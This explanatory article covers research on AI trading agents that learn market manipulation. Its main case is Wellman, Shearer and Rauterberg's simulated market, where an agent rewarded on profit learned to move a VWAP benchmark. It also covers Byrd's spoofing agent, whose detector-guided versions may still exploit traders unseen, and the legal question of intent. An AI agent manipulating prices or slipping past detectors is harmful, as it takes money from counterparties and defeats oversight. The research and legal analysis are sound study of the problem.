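# Michael Wellman on AI agents that learn to manipulate financial benchmarks

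## Financial benchmarks and the simulated market

Michael Wellman is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies the effects of artificial intelligence on financial markets. He built a simulated market with Megan Shearer, then a doctoral student in his group, and Gabriel Rauterberg, a law professor at the same university. The market contained a trading agent, a program that places its own orders. The agent's only reward was profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. A benchmark is a published number, such as an interest rate or an index, that summarises a market value and is used to set payments in contracts. Much of US manipulation law depends on the manipulator's intent, and nobody had instructed this agent to manipulate the benchmark.

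### Where the project came from

Wellman earned a PhD in artificial intelligence at MIT in 1988, worked on AI in the US Air Force, and has been on the Michigan faculty for more than thirty years. In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) called algorithmic trading the first widespread use of autonomous agents in a high-stakes field, meaning AI that decides without a human in the loop. In *Understanding the implications of advanced AI on financial markets*, Wellman (2024) explains that trading came first because a program only needs to read data feeds and submit orders, and because there is no time to consult a person when the first to react takes the profit. Trading firms keep their strategies secret, though, and Wellman conceded to the Senate that outsiders cannot measure how much AI the firms use. That secrecy was a major motive for his group's research,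 since a university can build its own trading agents, run them in a simulation and publish the results.

*Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) is a set of slides for a talk on 15 June 2016 at a colloquium on robust and beneficial AI. In it, Wellman imagined a general arbitrage program, one that profits when the same asset has different prices in different markets, and ranked what it might do by aggressiveness. The mildest version only searches for price differences. A more aggressive version moves prices on purpose to widen them, for instance by spoofing, which means placing orders it intends to cancel so that others misread supply and demand. The next steps are creating new opportunities, perhaps through new financial instruments, and subverting markets outright. Wellman then asked the question behind the benchmark work: "Can we automatically learn manipulation strategies?"

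Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) had analysed market manipulation as a reinforcement learning problem in *Learning Unfair Trading*, seven months before the talk. Wellman's group first worked on spoofing. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman simulated a market in which spurious orders mislead traders who watch the list of offers. Wellman and Rajan (2017), in *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents*, acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, for the wider project on AI threats to the financial system.

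Wellman's research on benchmarks began with a workshop paper, *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, in which Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) set up the market that this section describes. Their manipulator followed a fixed rule and learned nothing. They listed that as a limitation and suggested a more sophisticated manipulator that would take the state of the market into account. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in a working paper, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, compared the fixed rule with strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning. Wellman is a co-author of the 2023 version, which has the same title and appeared at ICAIF, a conference on AI in finance. Shearer led the research, according to *Senate testimony* (2023), Michigan Engineering's account of Wellman's appearance in Washington that September.

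### Benchmarks and how traders move them

A floating-rate loan might charge the borrower a benchmark interest rate plus two percentage points. The two sides never have to renegotiate the rate, because they have agreed to use a number that somebody else publishes. Derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, often settle against benchmarks too. *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters* (End, Haas and Leonard, 2026) puts the value of commercial contracts priced from benchmarks in the trillions of dollars. Anyone who can move a benchmark can therefore change the payments on every contract that refers to it, including contracts between strangers.

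The best-known case is LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, an estimate of what banks paid to borrow from one another. Each day a panel of large banks reported the rate at which each thought it could borrow, and the administrator dropped the highest and lowest rates and averaged the rest. A bank did not have to borrow at the rate it reported. The same banks held contracts whose value rose or fell with LIBOR, so a trader who stood to gain from a higher rate could ask the colleague who filed the bank's figure to raise it slightly. Shearer and colleagues estimate that LIBOR supported more than $300 trillion in loans. Convictions followed from 2012, although courts later overturned some.

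Regulators and academics responded by pressing for benchmarks based on actual transactions, such as the Secured Overnight Financing Rate in the United States. A bank can no longer move such a benchmark merely by reporting a false number, but it can still try to move it by trading. Zhang (2019) studies manipulation in markets of this kind, where contracts on oil, gold or cattle pay out according to the trade prices of the underlying asset. Someone with a large enough position in the contracts can afford to buy the asset at a bad price if the purchase lifts the benchmark. Shearer and colleagues point to alleged manipulation of two transaction-based benchmarks, the WM/Reuters closing rates for currencies in 2014 and the VIX, a measure of US stock market volatility, in 2018.

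Their own experiments use the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total value of all trades in a period divided by the total number of units traded. In an earlier theoretical study, Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak had found VWAP to be the most robust and least biased of the benchmark calculations they examined.

### A toy example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the experiments. Nine units of a security trade at 100,000 each. The manipulator then buys a tenth unit, also worth 100,000, and pays 102,500 for it. Had all ten traded at 100,000, VWAP would have been 100,000. Instead it is

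(9 × 100,000 + 102,500) ÷ 10 = 100,250,

a rise of 250. Suppose the manipulator also has benchmark holdings of 40 units, meaning contracts outside the market that together gain 40 for every point the benchmark rises. Those contracts gain 40 × 250 = 10,000. The overpriced purchase lost 2,500, which leaves a profit of 7,500. The seller of the tenth unit is 2,500 better off as well. All of this money comes from whoever took the other side of the benchmark contracts, who loses 10,000 and may never have traded the security at all.

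More generally, overpaying by an amount d on one of the N units traded raises VWAP by d/N. A manipulator with benchmark holdings of H units gains H × d/N and loses d, so the manipulation is profitable only when H is greater than N. Neither the size of the overpayment nor the number of units overpaid for affects this condition, because both change the gain and the loss in the same proportion. With holdings of 40, the manipulator breaks even when 40 units are traded and loses nine-tenths of whatever it overpaid when 400 are traded.

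This rule does not apply to the simulation. The toy manipulator chooses the price it pays, whereas a trader in the simulated market chooses only a limit price, the worst price it will accept. A buyer who bids 102,500 while a seller is already waiting at 100,300 pays 100,300. A high bid can also change how many units trade, and it can use up cheap offers that other buyers would have taken, which raises the prices of trades that don't involve the manipulator. The cost of manipulating is then no longer proportional to the movement of the benchmark, so finding out whether manipulation is profitable requires a simulation instead of a comparison of 40 with the number of trades.

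### The simulated market

Another advantage of simulation over historical data is that the researcher controls which traders try to manipulate, while an investigator with real trading records has to infer this. Theoretical models also avoid the problem, but Shearer and colleagues note that earlier ones left out the mechanics of trade. The benchmark study used MarketSim, a simulator that Elaine Wah first wrote to study traders who profit from tiny advantages in speed. *A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mascioli, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes MarketSim's history and presents a successor, PyMarketSim.

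In the simulated market of the 2019 workshop paper, traders exchange one security over 10,000 time steps. The market uses a limit order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy or sell, each with the worst price its sender will accept. Every order is for a single unit. A new order is filled immediately if it is compatible with one already on the list; otherwise it waits. The benchmark is the VWAP of all the trades, which the simulator computes at the end.

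The security has a fundamental value, its underlying worth, which drifts over time:

rₜ = κ r̄ + (1 − κ) rₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here rₜ is the fundamental value at step t, r̄ is its long-run mean of 100,000, and uₜ is a random shock with an average of zero. The value cannot fall below zero. The constant κ, set at 0.05, determines how strongly the value is pulled back towards the mean. At each step the value moves 5% of the way back to 100,000 and then receives a new shock. Half of any deviation is gone after about 14 steps.

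The simulated market has eleven traders. Ten are background traders, who hold nothing that depends on the benchmark. (Ten is convenient for the game-theoretic analysis and isn't based on a real market.) The eleventh has benchmark holdings of either +40 or −40, and so gains from a higher or a lower benchmark respectively. Each trader arrives at random, on average once every 200 steps, or about 50 times over the whole run. On arrival, it gets a reading of the fundamental value with some random error, withdraws any order it still has waiting, flips a fair coin to decide whether to buy or sell, and submits one new order.

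The model gives each trader private values, because traders who cared only about the fundamental value would have little reason to trade with one another. Private values stand for whatever makes a particular investor want more or less of the security, such as a need for cash or a wish to offset some other risk. A trader can be at most 10 units long (owning them) or 10 units short (owing them), so the simulator draws 20 private values for each trader from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 2,240. It sorts them so that each further unit is worth less to the trader than the one before. A trader values each unit at that unit's private value plus the trader's estimate of the fundamental value at the end of the run.

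At the end of the simulation, each trader's market surplus is its gain from trading, with its remaining units valued at the final fundamental value plus the private values. Background traders are scored on market surplus alone. The eleventh trader's total surplus also includes its benchmark holdings multiplied by the benchmark, which is its only incentive to manipulate.

### Zero-intelligence pricing

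The background traders set their prices with a zero-intelligence strategy, in which a buyer subtracts a random profit margin from its own valuation and a seller adds one. In the 2019 experiments, the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,000. With a margin of 400, a buyer who values the next unit at 101,000 bids 100,600, and a seller with the same valuation offers the unit at 101,400.

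Another parameter, η, sets how readily a trader accepts an offer already on the book. At η = 0.8, the trader accepts the best waiting offer if it yields at least 80% of the desired margin. The buyer in the example wanted a margin of 400 but will settle for 320, so it takes any unit on sale at 100,680 or less. Background traders choose only their value of η, with five options ranging from 0.1 (settle for almost anything) to 1.0 (insist on the full margin).

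Mascioli and colleagues trace this crude rule to work by Gode and Sunder, who used it to show that a market can reach competitive equilibrium without sophisticated traders. A zero-intelligence trader looks at the best waiting offer and draws no conclusions from past prices, so nobody can mislead it about what the security is worth. Spoofing works by deception, so Wang and Wellman's spoofing model needed background traders that study the order book to predict prices. The manipulator in the benchmark study's market deceives no one and has to move VWAP through its effect on real trades.

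### Three environments

Shearer and colleagues ran the market under three combinations of shock and noise to test whether their findings were robust. Shock is the random movement of the fundamental value at each step, and noise is the error in a trader's reading of that value. The typical sizes in the table are standard deviations.

| Environment | Shock variance | Typical shock | Noise variance | Typical reading error |
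|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shock, high noise | 100,000 | 316 | 1,000,000,000 | 31,600 |
| Medium shock, medium noise | 500,000 | 707 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| High shock, low noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |

The traders know how the fundamental value behaves and use Bayes' rule to weigh their readings accordingly. After a typical gap between arrivals, a trader should give a new reading about 0.1% of the weight in its estimate of the current value when noise is high, about 84% when it is medium, and nearly 100% when it is low.

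These look like three very different markets. The pull towards the mean undoes much of the difference, though, because what a trader needs is the value at the end of the run, and it estimates that as

(1 − ρ) × 100,000 + ρ × (its estimate of the current value), where ρ = 0.95 raised to the number of steps remaining.

With 100 steps left, ρ is about 0.006, so for the first 9,900 steps a trader should estimate that the final value will be very close to 100,000, whatever it has just observed. Only five or six of the roughly 550 arrivals in a run come later than that. Shearer and colleagues do not discuss this. If they used the published value of κ, prices in the three environments depend mostly on private values and random margins, which are the same in all three, so agreement between the environments is weaker evidence of robustness than it first appears.

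### Reinforcement learning

A zero-intelligence trader follows a rule that a person wrote, whereas reinforcement learning produces the rule by trial and error. The designer decides what the program can observe, what actions it can take, and what numerical reward it receives. At first the program acts more or less at random. Over many repetitions, training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely in similar situations. In deep reinforcement learning, training adjusts the many numbers in a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in the observations and outputs an action.

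For a trading agent, the observations might be the time remaining, the best prices on the book and its own holdings. The action is an order, and the natural reward is profit. But the final profit is known only when the run ends, after the agent has placed dozens of orders, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. Mascioli and colleagues explain that PyMarketSim can instead reward the agent at each arrival with the change in its cash plus the change in the value of its holdings since the previous arrival. These smaller rewards add up exactly to the final profit.

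Wellman considers the method especially important for trading because it produces a strategy without anyone explicitly programming how to respond to the market. Goldstein (2026), in a paper for the European Central Bank, similarly distinguishes older trading algorithms, which follow instructions, from newer ones, which find their own strategies. People still choose the reward. For a trader with 40 units of benchmark holdings, an ordinary measure of total profit already includes any gains from a shift in the benchmark.

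## How an agent rewarded for profit learned to manipulate

### The hand-written manipulator

In the 2019 experiments, the trader with benchmark holdings followed a rule that Shearer and colleagues wrote by hand. It works out a zero-intelligence price, exactly as a background trader would, and then shifts that price by a fixed offset ε in whichever direction helps its holdings:

price = zero-intelligence price + ε, with holdings of +40

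price = zero-intelligence price − ε, with holdings of −40

The offset applies to both purchases and sales. A trader that values the next unit at 101,000 and draws a margin of 400 would bid 100,600 if it were a background trader. With holdings of +40 and an offset of 2,500, it bids 103,100, 2,100 more than the unit is worth to it. If the coin flip makes it a seller, it asks 103,900 instead of 101,400. Its high bids lead to purchases at prices that raise VWAP, and its high asks keep it from selling at prices that would lower VWAP. With holdings of −40, the same trader subtracts the offset, so it bids 98,100 and asks 98,900.

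A background trader accepts a waiting offer only if it yields enough of the trader's desired margin. When the manipulator bids above its own valuation, it accepts the best offer priced between that valuation and its bid, even though it expects to lose money on the purchase.

The manipulator accepts these losses because its total surplus includes its benchmark holdings multiplied by VWAP. With VWAP near 100,000 and holdings of 40, that product is about 4 million whatever the manipulator does, so its incentive comes only from the part its orders can change. Raising VWAP by 100 points adds 4,000 to the product, four times the largest margin a background trader ever asks for.

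### Finding an equilibrium

Testing one offset against fixed opponents would be misleading, because the background traders might become more or less demanding once a manipulator is present. Shearer and colleagues therefore used empirical game-theoretic analysis. They simulated many strategy profiles, each of which lists the strategy every trader uses, and recorded the average payoffs. They then looked for an equilibrium, a profile in which no trader could raise its average payoff by being the only one to switch strategies. They started with a few strategies, found a candidate equilibrium, and checked whether any strategy they had left out would give a trader a higher average payoff. If one did, they added it and searched again, and they stopped when none did.

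The main difficulty is the amount of simulation required. Ten background traders choosing among five strategies produce 1,001 possible combinations, and five possible offsets for the manipulator bring the total to 5,005 profiles. Luck has a large effect on any single run, so the team ran each profile it examined at least 50,000 times. Covering all of them would have taken about 250 million runs. The team reduced this number with an approximation. When checking whether one background trader would switch strategies, it grouped the other nine into three blocs of three, with each bloc sharing a strategy. That leaves 35 combinations for the other nine instead of 715. Shearer and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria found this way are estimates.

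The manipulator could choose an offset of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. In each of the three environments, and for both directions of manipulation, the team found an equilibrium in which it chose 2,500. This is the main evidence that manipulation is profitable in this market, since the manipulator could have chosen zero and traded as an ordinary background trader. The best offset could still lie anywhere between 1,000 and 5,000. The paper does not explain why 5,000 did worse, but a larger offset probably leads the trader into more expensive purchases without moving VWAP enough to cover the extra cost.

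### Who gains and who loses

Shearer and colleagues compared these equilibria with ones in which the trader did not manipulate. The manipulator lost market surplus because it traded at prices that its own valuation did not justify, but it gained more than that on its benchmark holdings. The background traders' surplus rose because they took the other side of its bad trades. They therefore have no reason to avoid the manipulator or help stop it, which is a problem for a regulator that relies on complaints from market participants.

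The total market surplus of all eleven traders fell, so the background traders gained less than the manipulator lost on its trades. Suppose, for illustration, that the manipulator values a unit at 101,000 and buys it for 102,000 from a trader who values it at 101,800. The manipulator loses 1,000 and the seller gains 200. Total surplus falls by 800 because the unit has moved to a trader who values it less.

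As in the toy example, the holders of the opposite benchmark contracts pay for all this. The simulation does not include them, so Shearer and colleagues infer their loss by assuming that a benchmark contract only moves money between its two parties. Suppose the manipulator gains 10,000 on its contracts and loses 3,000 on its trading, while the background traders gain 2,200. Of the 10,000 the counterparties lose, the manipulator keeps 7,000, the background traders get 2,200 and 800 is wasted. Manipulation may also harm people outside the contracts. For example, a bank that sets its lending rates by a distorted benchmark will charge customers rates that do not reflect their risk.

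### The learning agent

A fixed offset cannot adjust to how full the order book is or how much time is left in the run. The later version of the study replaced the manipulator with an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning, which could vary its price with the state of the market. It could also choose any price in a continuous range, while the earlier manipulator chose from five offsets. The new agent's reward was the same total surplus, including the value of the benchmark holdings.

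The benchmark agent was trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, which uses two neural networks, an actor and a critic. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) describe both in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, where they train a different trading agent with the same algorithm. The actor takes in the current situation and outputs an action, which for the benchmark agent is a price. The critic takes in a situation and an action and estimates the total reward that will follow. The actor produces one price directly, and the critic is used only to improve the actor. Many simpler methods instead score every possible action and pick the best, which is impossible when the action can be any number.

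Training repeats a short cycle. The agent trades, with some random noise added to its actions so that it tries prices it would not otherwise choose, and the program stores what happened. It then draws a random batch of past experiences and adjusts the critic so that its estimate moves closer to

reward just received + γ × (critic's estimate for the next situation),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 (0.99 in the study by Tsaknaki and colleagues) that gives later rewards a little less weight. Finally, the program adjusts the actor so that its price shifts in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The noise shrinks as training goes on.

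This cycle can teach the agent to manipulate the benchmark even though nothing in it refers to manipulation. Early in training, the noise will sometimes produce a bid well above what the unit is worth to the agent. The trade loses money, but it raises VWAP slightly, which increases the value of the agent's holdings. If that gain tends to be larger than the loss, the critic's estimates for high bids go up and the actor learns to bid higher.

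The learned strategy beat the hand-written one, and it too traded at a loss to move the benchmark. Shearer and Rauterberg report the same pattern as in 2019. Market surplus was lower for both the manipulator and the traders as a group, but total surplus was higher once the benchmark holdings were counted. This is open-market manipulation, which means moving a price with real trades, without false statements or fake orders.

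### "Without being told to"

The agent learned to manipulate without being told to, in the sense that nobody specified an offset, a direction or the idea of losing money on trades to gain elsewhere. The researchers specified a market, a range of prices and a reward.

The agent's reward included 40 units of benchmark holdings. With holdings of zero, the agent would maximise only market surplus, as the background traders do, and buying a unit for more than it is worth would be a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that a general-purpose learning method can find manipulation when the reward makes it profitable, not that a trading agent will manipulate without that incentive. Wellman's group was also looking for this result, having asked since 2016 whether a program could learn manipulation strategies.

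The result still matters to trading firms, because a firm that holds benchmark contracts and trains an agent on its total profit creates the same incentive, perhaps without anyone noticing. Keeping the contracts out of the reward would remove the incentive in this experiment.

### Limits of the simulation

The simulated market has only one manipulator. In a real market, traders with opposite benchmark positions might push against each other, but the experiments did not test whether their efforts would cancel out or just waste more money. The background traders are also simple. They could at least change how demanding they were in the 2019 equilibria, but they do not adapt to the learned agent, so it never faces opponents who notice that someone keeps overpaying and raise their prices.

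VWAP is the only benchmark formula in the study, and Shearer and colleagues note that many real benchmarks use far more complex calculations, which could be easier or harder to manipulate. The model also uses no real market data. With eleven traders, each order affects the average price much more than it would in a large currency or bond market, so the size of the manipulator's profit is weak evidence of what a real firm could earn.

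### Learning to spoof

Experiments by other researchers help answer the question about the reward, because their agents had no benchmark contracts and could profit only from trading. The market in *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) has 1,000 traders who rely on their own valuations and ten fast traders who predict prices from the order book. Unlike the background traders in the benchmark study, the fast traders can be misled by fake orders.

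Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a detector, a neural network that reads twenty consecutive actions and outputs a score between 0 (honest) and 1 (spoofing). Byrd then replaced the program with a reinforcement learning agent whose reward was trading profit minus a small cost for each request to the exchange. One version could only buy, sell or do nothing. An unconstrained version could also place bids slightly below the market price, refresh them and cancel them. Two further versions could take the same actions as the unconstrained one, but a high score from the detector reduced the reward for a profitable trade in one version and made the suspicious action less likely in the other.

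| Agent | Average detector reading | Agent's average daily profit | Fast traders' average daily result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, sell or do nothing | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unconstrained | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Guided through the reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Guided through the choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The unconstrained agent learned to spoof even though its reward depended only on trading results. The table shows its profit at the largest order size Byrd tried, and with smaller orders it made as much as $120,997 a day. However, Byrd had already written a profitable spoofing policy with the same set of actions, so the agent only had to combine actions it was given.

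Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The last column gives some reason to doubt this, because the fast traders still lost about 48 times as much to the guided agents as to the agent that could not spoof. The guided agents may have exploited them in a way that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

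Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, derives conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to spoof, and uses real data to find that conditions on the Nasdaq stock exchange are favourable to it. This makes the danger of spoofing less hypothetical, but it does not show how easily an agent could move a benchmark.

### When volatility hides the opportunity

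Tsaknaki and colleagues study an agent that must start and finish with no holdings, so any profit has to come from moving the price. This is possible in their market because a trade of size v permanently moves the price by an amount proportional to v raised to the power 0.1, so buying 15 units at once moves it only about 31% more than buying one. Buying one unit at each of 15 steps therefore pushes the price up much further than selling all 15 at once pushes it down. The agent also pays a temporary cost that grows with the size of each trade, which limits how far it can take this strategy.

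The agent trained on 500 simulated trading episodes and learned to buy for the first 20 steps and sell everything at the last. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a method that already had the correct formula for the market but had to estimate the formula's parameters from data. They then tested the strategies in 1,000 fresh simulations at each of three levels of volatility:

- At the lowest level (0.002), the agent made a small but statistically significant profit. The estimation method earned more when it had 5,000 sample orders, and lost money on average when it had 500.
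- At the middle level (0.003), the agent was again profitable and did better than the estimation method with either sample size.
- At the highest level (0.0168), no method made a statistically significant profit, even when it had the true formula and parameters.

Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the highest level from the volatility of Microsoft shares. The agent succeeded in markets about six to eight times calmer than this realistic case. In this model, a known strategy still has an expected profit when volatility is high, but random price movements are so large that 1,000 trials are too few to distinguish that profit from luck.

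Part of the pattern the agent learned was built into the set-up. At each step, its reward was the price times the amount bought, minus a cost, which in itself favours buying. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. The agent also had to finish with no holdings, which forced it to make the opposite trade at the end.

### Planning agents and trend-followers

A study by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology adds agents that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the research to general readers in October. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with a few informed speculators and a group of positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they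 fall. The speculators can profit by buying together, letting these investors push the price higher, and then selling to them.

Such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others do. If the bubble never forms, the others have little way to punish anyone who didn't join in. Even so, agents with an explicit planning component learned to coordinate without communicating, by following rules triggered when the price crossed certain thresholds. They settled on these destabilising strategies when trend-following was strong.

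Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, contrasts planning agents with simpler learning agents, which only react to past outcomes and did not produce the same pattern. In Goldstein's example, the asset's fundamental value rises, and the planning agents push the price well beyond it, then unwind their positions as the price returns to that value.

Goldstein thinks such simulations are credible guides to real markets because an AI agent, unlike a human volunteer, does not know that it is in a laboratory. The agent may well behave the same way in a real market, but that market may behave differently from the simulated one. Tsaknaki and colleagues show that such differences matter. The same algorithm found a reliable profit in a calm market, but at the volatility of a real share, they could not distinguish any profit from chance.

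## Intent and liability when no person chose the strategy

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US markets in shares and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices most derivatives. To win a manipulation case, either agency generally has to prove scienter (a guilty state of mind close to intent) and a manipulative act. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, expects both to be hard to prove when the trader is a program that found its strategy by itself.

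### Why purpose carries so much weight

Some manipulative acts, such as planting false rumours or trading with oneself to fake demand, are easy to recognise because honest traders have no reason to do them. Open-market manipulation is harder to identify because a purchase meant to push up a price leaves the same record as a purchase by someone who simply wants the shares.

In a case that ended in 2007, the company ATSI accused investors of selling its shares short to drive down the price, so that they would get more shares when they converted another investment. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the claim and held that even heavy short selling is not manipulative by itself. In the later Lek Securities case, a New York trial judge let the SEC pursue its claim that traders had traded shares at a loss to move option prices and profit on the options.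 A jury found against the traders. Selling short and trading at a loss are both lawful, so each case depended on what the traders were trying to do. The Second Circuit wrote in *United States v. Phillips* (2025) that intent is sometimes "the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation".

Purpose is hard to establish even when the trader is a person. Wellman, Rauterberg and Shearer make this point in a 2021 draft written with Michael Barr, another Michigan law professor, who later became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In their example, a trader buys 1,000 shares for $55,000 on one venue and sells them for $57,000 on another. The $2,000 could be an ordinary arbitrage profit, or it could come from manipulation if the trader bought heavily on one venue to raise the price on the other. The trades and the profit are the same in both cases, and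 anyone under investigation will say it was arbitrage.

### Whether real trades can be manipulation

Federal courts have disagreed about whether a bad purpose is enough to make real trades unlawful. In 1985 John Mulheren bought 75,000 shares of Gulf & Western, and the price reached $45. The speculator Ivan Boesky then sold a large block back to the company at that price. The Second Circuit overturned Mulheren's conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had not proved that he bought only to move the price. The judges also had misgivings about the theory that buying shares solely to affect their price could be a crime, and accepted it only for the sake of argument.

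In 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's findings against Donald Koch, an investment adviser who bought shares near the end of the day to lift their closing prices. The court held that intent is enough, even if the attempt fails. The Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, had required more than intent in 2001, holding that a manipulator must put false information into the market or create a false impression of supply and demand.

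The Second Circuit has since moved much closer to the Washington court's position. In October 2017, Neil Phillips's hedge fund paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any time before early January. On 26 December, with European and American markets closed, Phillips told a banker to sell dollars for rand at whatever price buyers were bidding. In less than an hour he sold $725 million, the rate fell from about 12.58 to 12.499, and he told the banker to stop.

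Phillips's trades, much like the benchmark agent's, were real trades with willing counterparties, made to trigger a payment under a contract outside the market. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in September 2025. The court rejected his argument that manipulation must be the trader's only purpose. It approved a jury instruction with a but-for test, under which the trades were manipulative if Phillips would not have made them at those times and in those amounts without an intent to deceive.

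Courts in other regions need not follow this ruling. Phillips was also convicted under commodities law, although the judges reasoned from nearly identical wording in securities law. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, but his main argument there was that the United States had no jurisdiction, according to The Full FX's *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*. Still, the court that doubted the theory in 1991 has now upheld a criminal conviction based on it.

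The fact that an exchange's software accepted every order is not a complete defence either. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) discusses Avraham Eisenberg, whom prosecutors accused of manipulating a crypto token. A judge overturned his convictions but did not accept that one platform's rules could excuse trades that moved prices on others.

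Phillips's case also shows how closely the two elements are connected. He paid real money at prices other traders had bid, so the deception was in his hidden purpose. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether he meant to send a false price signal, and added that a trade is not manipulative if the market knows its terms and purpose. Bankers at Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, the firms that had to pay out on the option, testified that knowing his purpose could have affected their decision to pay. If nobody had such a purpose, a court may struggle to find a manipulative act.

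### The argument of the 2021 draft

Barr and his co-authors begin by claiming that a person who deliberately traded as their agent did would almost certainly break the law. Rauterberg, writing alone in January 2025, was a little more cautious and said that such a person would "plausibly" have committed manipulation. The Phillips decision, eight months later, supports the stronger wording, at least when the benchmark contract is a CFTC-regulated derivative.

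Their next premise is that the designer wanted only profit. That fairly describes the agent's instructions, but someone who wants only profit can still know how a program will earn it. Phillips also wanted profit. The important question is what the designer knew or suspected, and the draft's argument is strongest when the designer neither knew nor suspected anything.

The draft then points out that the agent has no mental state the law recognises. It is not a legal person, so a court cannot convict or fine it. A company can be guilty of manipulation, but its intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and here none of them chose the strategy. Similarly, *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Polk, quotes Joe Hall, a partner there, as saying that manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents threaten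 this assumption "in a particularly direct way".

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have always used intent as a practical tool for assigning blame and managing risk, and that it need not be a fact about someone's inner life. Judges infer intent from conduct, attribute one person's intent to another, and sometimes rely on fictions. If they are right, an AI agent's lack of a mind is less of an obstacle to finding intent than it seems.

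A developer could apply the but-for test from Neil Phillips's trial to a trading agent by training the same agent again with benchmark holdings of zero and running it in the same simulated market. If the agent stops buying units for more than they are worth, it was making those purchases to move the benchmark. Prosecutors can't repeat Phillips's trading without his option, so in this respect an agent's purpose may be easier to establish than a person's.

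But this would only establish what the trades were for. The jury also had to find that Phillips acted willfully, with a purpose to disobey or disregard the law, and retraining an agent cannot prove that. A functional account of intent is therefore more promising in civil cases than in criminal ones, unless the evidence also shows what some person knew.

The draft's last premise is that a neural network's strategy may be impossible to put into words, which makes it hard to prove that the agent sent a false price signal or that its trades caused a price change. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. An investigator who cannot explain the network can still examine its orders, and might find that it overpaid whenever the firm's benchmark contracts stood to gain. Courts already draw conclusions from such patterns. In the case of Michael Coscia, a trader convicted of spoofing, the judges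 treated highly unusual trading as support for the jury's finding of fraudulent intent. But Coscia had commissioned his software for spoofing, so the pattern could reveal a person's intent.

Proving an effect on the price is difficult but not always necessary. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to show that Phillips created an artificial price, because they had proved fraudulent intent. Another provision of the same statute covers manipulation without fraud, such as abuse of market power. Under that provision, the government must prove that the defendant could influence prices, that an artificial price existed, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant specifically intended to cause it. Both provisions therefore require proof of some form of intent.

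### Wellman's "AI loophole"

In his own testimony to the US Senate in September 2023, Wellman argued more generally that laws usually assume people make decisions, so they may fail to hold anyone accountable when AI makes them. He called this an "AI loophole" and gave the self-taught manipulator as one example. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked him whether someone who programmed a system only to maximise profit could be liable for manipulation (*Senate Hearing 118-483*). Wellman deferred to his law school colleagues, saying he understood from them that the law is "at best unclear". In comments to Michigan Engineering, he called for ways to "define intent in the context of an AI system".

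Another exchange at the hearing suggests that the loophole is narrower than Wellman's general statement implies. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Melissa Koide, head of the research organisation FinRegLab, whether a lender could discriminate and then blame its AI. Koide answered that the lender remains legally responsible. A practice can violate US fair-lending law because of its unequal effects, without proof that anyone meant to discriminate, so it matters much less who or what made the decision. Wellman was less sure that discrimination law would cover everything an AI model might do. Still, the loophole is widest where liability depends on a state of mind.

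Many such laws have nothing to do with trading. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette imagine an AI agent that concludes a hospital needs more income to survive and begins assigning inaccurate billing codes that inflate what the government pays. The federal crime of health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and it is hard to say who did here. They also give the example of a small securities firm that uses an AI agent alongside its human traders.

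### What the developer knew

Daniel Gorfine, a former chief innovation officer at the CFTC, gave the Senate committee the most direct reply to Wellman. He argued that a firm should identify the risk of manipulation when it builds a model and add controls against it. Someone who wilfully avoids doing so sounded "reckless" to him. He had not checked whether recklessness would satisfy the intent requirement, but thought it came "very close".

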